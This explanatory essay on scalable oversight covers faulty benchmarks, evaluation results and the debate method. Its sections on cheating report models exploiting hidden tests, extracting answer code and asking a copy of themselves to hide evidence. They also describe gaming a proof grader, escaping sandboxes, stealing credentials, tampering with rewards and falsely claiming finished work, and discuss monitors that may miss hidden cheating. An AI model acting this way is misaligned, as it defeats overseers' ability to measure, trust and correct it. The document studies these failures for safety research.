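An automatic check can also reject many correct solutions. A test may require a function name or error message that the task description never mentions, so correct programs fail. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software-repair tasks, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so that share does not apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty. OpenAI also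 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

Tests that reject correct solutions understate a model's ability and can also distort its training. If they reject every honest solution that the policy can write, only dishonest ones can earn a reward, so training can reinforce only those. A score near 100 per cent on a benchmark with many such tests is suspicious, because the model has either guessed unstated requirements or seen the answers.

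Evaluators can deliberately set tasks that have no legitimate solution, so that any success must be an exploit. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include such a task, a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted scope.

### What cheating does to a measurement

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could not produce a reliable estimate of its ability. METR usually measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the horizon from how consistently the model finishes them.

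METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats these attempts.

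| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats successfully on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if METR counts the cheats as failures, 50 per cent if it excludes them and 70 per cent if it counts them as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so the scoring of a few long tasks can change it substantially.

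METR wants to know how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, and none of the three rules measures this. Counting cheats as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding them assumes that the tasks where the model cheated were no harder for it than the rest, and it also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

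Those other scores came from OpenAI, and the evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review was meant to check for confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. METR also warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

A team at Berkeley built an agent to test how high a system could score by cheating alone. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent solved no tasks but scored 100 per cent on six of eight benchmarks for AI agents, about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on OSWorld. On those six benchmarks, every answer was accepted and none was correct, so the judge–truth gap was 1, the largest possible. The experiment shows how weak the benchmarks are, but it does not show that any published score came from cheating.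 The team designed its agent to exploit the scoring, whereas an ordinary model has to find and exploit the weakness by itself.

#### Gray Swan's comparison of models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for leading models as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

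| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The announcement by Gray Swan (2026) differs slightly. It gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 per cent for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, and it lists GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra.

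If each of the 25 scenarios were run once, a single exploit would give a rate of 4 per cent, so a figure of 0.8 per cent must average over repeated runs or graded scores. If the scenarios count equally, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would also score 4 per cent, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from one scenario. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much more informative, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8 per cent. The rates depend on which loopholes the scenarios contain, and they do not show how often a model cheats in normal use.

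Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with them. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Others can examine and cite the results.

When a benchmark records only the exploits it detects, a low rate can also mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it has become better at hiding it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

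### Checking mathematical proofs

How easily a model can exploit an evaluator depends on what the evaluator checks, as mathematical proofs illustrate. Software can check every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean, but a person or a judge has to read a prose proof, the kind mathematicians write for one another.

The result of Lean's proof check can serve directly as a training reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with a reward for each *tactic*, a command that carries out one step. When Lean reports an error in a tactic, the method treats that tactic and all later ones as wrong. The tactic rewards indicate where a failed proof went wrong, but they reward a weaker condition than a complete proof, because a tactic can be valid without bringing the proof closer to its goal.

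A policy has almost no way to get Lean to accept an invalid derivation in a complete proof, but it can exploit errors in the statement being proved. Someone has to translate the original problem into Lean, and Lean cannot check that the translation means what its author intended. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a translator uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers, a claim that some difference is never negative becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Contradictory assumptions in a translation are worse, because they can be used to prove anything.

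This is still much better than reading prose proofs. An expert can check the formal statement once, before training, and every proof of it that Lean accepts is then sound. The benefit disappears if the policy also writes the statement, because it can earn the reward by proving something easier.

Every step of a prose proof has to be checked, and models do this unreliably. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different grading prompts. With a general prompt, the model accepted 87 per cent of the correct proofs, but only 33 per cent of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, it accepted 56 per cent of the correct proofs, and 76 per cent of the proofs it accepted were correct. For every 100 correct proofs in the test set, the model therefore accepted about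 173 wrong ones with the general prompt and about 18 with the stricter one. The stricter prompt reduced wrong acceptances by about 90 per cent, but it also reduced correct acceptances by about a third.

#### How a policy exploited MiniMax's proof grader

*MaxProof*, an account on the website of the AI company MiniMax, describes how the company trained its M2 series of models to write prose proofs, with such a reader as the single judge. The judge graded each proof against a rubric, and the training scores kept improving. MiniMax then compared them with an independent scorer's and found that the share of proofs with a high training score (at least 0.7) but a low independent one (at most 0.3) had risen from about 2.9 to 8.0 per cent. That is a share of all the proofs, so the false-positive rate among wrong proofs must have been higher.

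The proofs had also changed in appearance. Their average length nearly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Headings such as "Step N" and sections called "Verification" spread to 70 to 80 per cent of proofs. The share that opened with "We are given..." rose from 10 to 90 per cent. At the hardest points, the policy sometimes wrote that a result "can be shown" without proving it. MiniMax says such gaps are easy for a person to spot, but a single judge sometimes scored these proofs far too high.

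For its next series, M3, MiniMax decided that a low false-positive rate mattered more than average accuracy, even if the evaluator then rejected more good proofs. Its new procedure works in four steps:

1. Simple rules give a score of zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long ones.
2. A model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style has less effect on the score.
3. Three differently configured verifiers, built on more than one model, grade the proof between 0 and 1. Some have a rubric, and some look for errors without one.
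4. The lowest of the scores becomes the reward.

Under this rule, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.2, the lowest score, rather than their average of 0.67. A policy has to satisfy all the verifiers at once, which leaves fewer flaws to exploit. MiniMax also discards groups of proofs with nearly equal scores, because the small differences are probably noise. When the finished model searches for proofs, a separate instruction requires the verifier to distinguish what the proof contains from what the verifier worked out itself. MiniMax counts this among its most valuable changes, which fits the evidence that rubric judges often give credit for things an answer never stated.

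*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, above the human gold-medal threshold on both. The scores came from a system that generates many candidate proofs, repairs them and picks a winner by tournament. They are evidence that the whole system works well, but not of how much the new evaluator contributed to the improvement. MiniMax gives no figure for M3 to compare with the 8.0 per cent, so we can't tell from its account how far exploitation fell.

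The method also would not transfer easily to a developer that already has the most capable model. MiniMax used other companies' leading models as verifiers because its own were not yet good enough at checking proofs. Its evaluator was therefore at least as strong as its policy, which developers cannot assume in scalable oversight. Taking the lowest score also helps less when the verifiers share a weakness, as Zhou found when a policy learned to fool a unanimous panel.

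*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar rule with a single verifier, which checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If each check has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw, all eight miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. If that chance is 95 per cent, all eight miss it 66 per cent of the time. Repetition therefore removes random errors but not consistent ones. It also causes more correct proofs to be rejected. A verifier that accepts correct proofs 95 per cent of the time on each check would accept only 66 per cent of them overall.

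The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* did considerably better than GPT-5.5 on proofs excluded from its training. But MiniMax concluded from its own experience that accuracy on a fixed set of proofs is a poor predictor of whether a verifier will stay reliable when used to train a model.

### What models carry over from rewarded cheating

Some evidence suggests that a model that cheats in training learns something broader than how to cheat on the training tasks, which makes the cheating matter more. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users wanted and what the grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and versions from later in training did so more.

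In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about possible exploits through specially written documents, then trained it in coding environments taken from Anthropic's real training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although none of this had earned a reward. Further training with human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks.

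In August 2026 Anthropic researchers described a larger experiment, in which they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. This was meant to simulate a real training run in which developers made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons if a grader would reward it.

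Both Anthropic experiments showed that rewarding cheating can lead to serious misbehaviour in new situations, but they differed in how far it spread. The 2025 model sabotaged safety research. The 2026 researchers found no evidence of research sabotage or self-preservation, and their model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a way to score highly by misbehaving. Its misbehaviour appeared to be aimed almost entirely at scoring highly on the current task, while the 2025 model's was less obviously connected to any score.

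The narrower pattern may not be safer, because ordinary tests of a model's behaviour often have no visible grader. The 2026 researchers found it very hard to tell from such tests that anything was wrong with their model.

Experiments on openly available models have found less spread. One group trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without teaching them the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, and both also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. They scored about zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour taken from the 2025 study. The researchers suspect that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, though they acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce one. The specially written documents in the 2025 experiment may also explain the difference, since they could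 have taught the model to treat all exploits as one kind of bad behaviour.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. When researchers fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, the cheating spread to other problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models.

The August experiment makes it plausible that rewarded cheating contributed to the real incidents of 2026 in which models attacked outside systems during evaluations, and the researchers tentatively call it a risk factor. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause when it assessed the incidents involving its own models.

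#### Permission to cheat

One way to limit the spread is to tell the model during training that exploiting the evaluation is acceptable, which researchers call *inoculation prompting*. Permission makes a successful exploit a way of following instructions, so rewarding it no longer reinforces acting against the developer's wishes. In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, this framing reduced the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. Rogero notes that developers can still see from such cheating which of their tasks are exploitable.

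Nobody fully understands why it works. One possible explanation is that models generalise from defiance, in which case stronger prohibitions during training should make the spread worse. The group that trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b tested this by taking a model that had already learned to cheat and telling it that cheating was never acceptable. The model cheated less for a while and then returned to its earlier rate, but the wider misbehaviour still did not appear. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because these models had shown almost no spread to begin with.

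The protection is also incomplete. Rogero cites work from April 2026 which found that common remedies of this sort can leave the misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. The researchers who proposed inoculation prompting recommend it as one defence among several.

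## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

The hope for scalable oversight usually rests on the argument that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one, so a weaker overseer can grade a stronger model, and developers can safely train the model on those grades.

Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the first step. He listed it among five reasons for optimism in a December 2022 post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said it holds for "a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research". He said the same of academic research in general in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If he is right, AI systems could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe,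 and people would only have to judge the results.

For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than producing one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

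### Problems that are harder to check

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that such examples are a biased sample. Factoring belongs to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from NP therefore show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether it halts.

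A commenter on the post points out that Cook's example also works in reverse. Producing a product of two primes takes one multiplication, but checking that someone else's 2,000-digit number is such a product means factoring it. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends partly on the evidence that comes with it.

Another commenter uses this point to defend delegating work to AI. An overseer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Many websites similarly accept only simple formatting from users, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless. But such an overseer also rejects good work that it cannot follow, which may include a stronger model's most valuable work.

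Wentworth replies that checking becomes hard when an adversary is looking for programs that seem obviously to halt but don't. He adds that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The commenter answers that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may be enough with a contractor who fears losing a client, but it is not enough for a training signal if the chance varies between kinds of error, because a policy can learn to switch from a kind of bluff the evaluator often catches to one it never catches.

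### Which kind of checking training relies on

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean that an overseer can check a typical answer from someone who was trying to be right. It can also mean that the overseer can check the best result of a search for answers it will accept, or that it can check an answer with help from an expert it has no reason to trust.

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 50 of a program's 1,000 functions. If a careless programmer has left 20 bugs at random, each in a different function, the reviewer has about a 65 per cent chance of reading at least one faulty function. But if a company collects thousands of programs and keeps only those in which this reviewer finds nothing, the remaining bugs will tend to be in functions the reviewer doesn't read, or of a kind the reviewer doesn't recognise. A second review by the same person will therefore find few of them. If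 another programmer points to a function and explains what is wrong with it, the reviewer has to read only that function.

In everyday life, people mostly check typical answers, but training on an overseer's grades searches for answers that the overseer accepts. In a study by Wen and colleagues, for example, raters accepted many more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained this way than before. A commenter on Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* made the same objection to delegating alignment research, arguing that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

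Help from an expert makes some checks much easier. An expert can show that a program has a security hole by giving the reviewer one input that breaks it, but showing that the program has no holes requires ruling out every possible attack. The commenter who defended delegation looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose competitors hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth was not persuaded, because people would rarely notice a flaw that stays hard to recognise even after an explanation. He took the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that such flaws exist.

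The commenter proposed settling the question in areas where claimed flaws can be tested, for instance by having the expert carry out the attack. That would show whether people can recognise real flaws, but it doesn't help when the expert reports none. A reviewer can then trust the program only if the expert would have found and reported any serious flaw. Debate is meant to create a motive to find and report flaws by rewarding an opposing model for exposing them.

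### What the measurements show

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much judges help with typical answers. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The judges saw each question and a proposed answer, but no correct answer. The researchers' measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the notation used earlier for accuracy and error rates, this works out as

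gain = A(1 − A)(1 − M − F) / (share of all answers accepted)

For the weak policy in the earlier example, the gain is 49 percentage points before training. After training, the evaluator accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, so the gain falls to zero. The gain also approaches zero as A approaches 0, because there are few right answers to find, and as A approaches 1, because there are few wrong ones to remove.

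To test verifier gain, Lu and colleagues let a model answer each question up to ten times, stopping when a judge accepted an answer. Across 144 model-judge pairs, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. Models gained least from judging their own answers, and the better solvers gained no more from this than the others. Judges from a different model family helped most, especially on mathematical and logical tasks.

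One likely reason is that some newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers but only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after this checking are ones the model has already missed once, so a model that can solve most problems of a certain kind isn't necessarily good at spotting its remaining mistakes. None of the models had trained against the judges, and an overseer would probably see smaller gains after such training.

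In earlier work on how models can help human overseers, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) compared models' ability to generate answers, to discriminate between good and bad ones, and to critique them by stating what is wrong. The gap between discriminating and critiquing matters for oversight because, if a model can tell that an answer is bad but cannot explain why, the overseer has no stated flaw to check and must rely on the model's word.

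*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises experiments in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to critique. Whether oversight gets easier as models grow therefore depends on whether their skill as critics increases faster than the difficulty of critiquing their outputs. The original experiments used models from 2022, so they are a poor guide to which increases faster today.

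#### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the capability gap directly. They used four games between an overseer and a stronger system: the party game Mafia, debate, finding a backdoor hidden in code, and a wargame. They measured capability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In chess, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of

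1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a player 400 points weaker can expect about one point from eleven games. Oversight games need not follow the chess formula exactly, because the rules can favour the overseer.

The researchers also considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed Elo gap, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to work. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. Unlike much of the work people want to oversee, the games also have clear winners.

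### Testing oversight where experts know the answer

With sandwiching, researchers can measure oversight on harder material, because experts can mark the non-experts' verdicts afterwards. Bowman and colleagues tried this with exam questions and short stories. If a method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts supervise a model that knows more than any person.

An experiment that tests the argument for scalable oversight needs a model that is stronger than its overseers and has been trained on their verdicts. The two main human studies each lack one of these, since Bowman and colleagues did not train their assistant and Wen and colleagues trained only small models.

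Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest two sources of tasks for further tests. One is work that a specialist can judge easily but a non-specialist cannot. The other is research completed after the model's training data ends, so the result is known but the model has not seen it. Either kind of task could show that an oversight method fails. A success would be harder to interpret, because the difference between a novice and an expert may not resemble that between an expert and a superhuman model. Experts share methods and standards of evidence that a future model might not use.

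### Alignment research as the hard case

Alignment research is a hard test of Leike's claim, because a convincing error could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies whether the next is safe. The agents produce an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing its own goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it.

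*Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks* lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. Developers cannot test the answer by releasing the large model where it could do serious harm. If they train agents on human approval of such judgements, the errors that remain will be mostly ones that people miss.

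Another task of this kind is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 5 per cent. A reviewer who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong. The problem is worse when AI agents do the research, because agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same assumptions.

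Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Many current errors are easier to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. A false claim of success is much harder to expose on an open research question.

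#### Research with a score

Agents do much better when researchers can measure success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

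The researchers took several precautions against exploitation. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further test. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

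For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

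Some of the agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor detected no cheating in the methods reported as winners. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

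In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 supplied training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent in an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This suggests that a weaker model can improve a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that same audit, so this experiment, unlike the main ones, offers little evidence that the improvement would carry over to a different test.

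#### Research without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

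Both papers were clearly rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The agents used less than half of their model budget. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

Over dozens of revisions, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' work, and they raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. In these cases, finding the flaws was easier than fixing them, which fits Leike's claim.

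But the reviewers in this study were unusually well placed to judge the papers, because they had spent months answering the same question. Kirgis and colleagues also say that such reviews take days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study shows that experts who have already done a piece of research can recognise a poor attempt at it, but not that they could catch a good imitation, since the agents had not been trained to win these reviewers' approval.

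Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of that year's submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If peer review accepts a bad paper 10 per cent of the time, a developer who submits 20 different bad papers has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. This is a serious problem for the claim that academic research is easy to evaluate.

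The same model did the main work in both studies, so its ability alone cannot explain the different results. The agents with benchmarks could try a method, see its score and build on whatever worked, while the others had to judge their own progress. The tasks also differed in other ways, and two papers are a very small sample, but the results suggest that automation will come sooner to the parts of alignment research that have a trustworthy score.

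#### Can alignment research be made measurable?

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its work on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He remains optimistic because researchers have found ways, such as automated audits of a model's behaviour, to measure progress in many areas of alignment. He adds that agents could try many ideas without much research judgement, discard most of them and replicate the interesting results, and that people should be able to follow the work of an AI that does research at roughly their own level.

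A reader of the post objects that fuzzy judgements come up throughout ordinary work, not only in separate tasks that someone can check. An agent writing ordinary research code makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Human science corrects many errors because different groups make different ones, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. One answer is that most of these choices don't affect the conclusion and people can still examine the important results. That seems reasonable as long as people can tell which results are important.

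Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) proposes turning questions about a model into programs. For instance, a program could check whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests by giving it the same tasks with and without a "safety eval" label and having a judge rate the skill of its replies. Running the program establishes what it outputs, but the judge may have rated the replies incorrectly, or the comparison may not capture what people meant by the question, much as a valid formal proof may prove the wrong statement.

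Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that current models are not aligned enough to automate alignment research. He thinks the field has put too little effort into making models better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite him on models' tendency to oversell incomplete work, which is most harmful when nobody can quickly tell how much is missing. One reply to Greenblatt was that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly and don't take strategic steps to hide them. He largely agreed that models admit their mistakes, but was less sure that they don't strategically hide them.

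If the reply is right, an overseer can learn a lot just by asking the model. However, a model can admit only to mistakes it is aware of, and an agent that has misjudged what an experiment implies may sincerely report that nothing is wrong. If developers rewarded models for reassuring answers to such questions, they would also create another evaluator to exploit.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that automation could fail in many ways but thinks developers should try extremely hard to make it work. Making very capable systems safe may take an enormous amount of research in a short time. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful models while safety research still depends on a few people, those people may not keep up.

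## How debate is meant to expose errors

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for a weaker judge to supervise strong models, which can expose each other's errors.

### The debate game

Two models each answer a question. They choose their own answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one model's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards a model can give its answer without one.

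Debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, lying is a losing strategy against a competent opponent, and training should push both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues think the claim should be tested in each setting. It also requires opponents of similar strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same model for both roles meets this requirement.

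*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate continues until one side has no useful reply. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob has already shown that Alaska was not the best answer. This rule keeps debates short because each one follows a single line of argument.

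### Narrowing a long argument to one step

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take far too long to check directly. As a small example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and test whether one number is prime. In each round, Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half he says is wrong.

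| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but at each split her counts for the two halves must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is wrong. If she had given the true count, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. For a count of the primes below a billion, the debate takes about 30 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

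Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how far this can go. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one model supplies an answer with evidence and H checks it, the method reaches NP, the problems with easily checked solutions. Debate adds replies, and replies to replies. Alice has a winning strategy on question q if

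∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H rules for her. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games with a limit on the number of turns.

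This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real models have to learn to play, and Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of scalable oversight should focus on learning.

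### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he knew the true count in every half. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report on debates between people about questions where the flaw was harder to locate. These were mostly simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

Some early problems with debate had solutions. One such problem was that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the researchers' remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to what has happened since.

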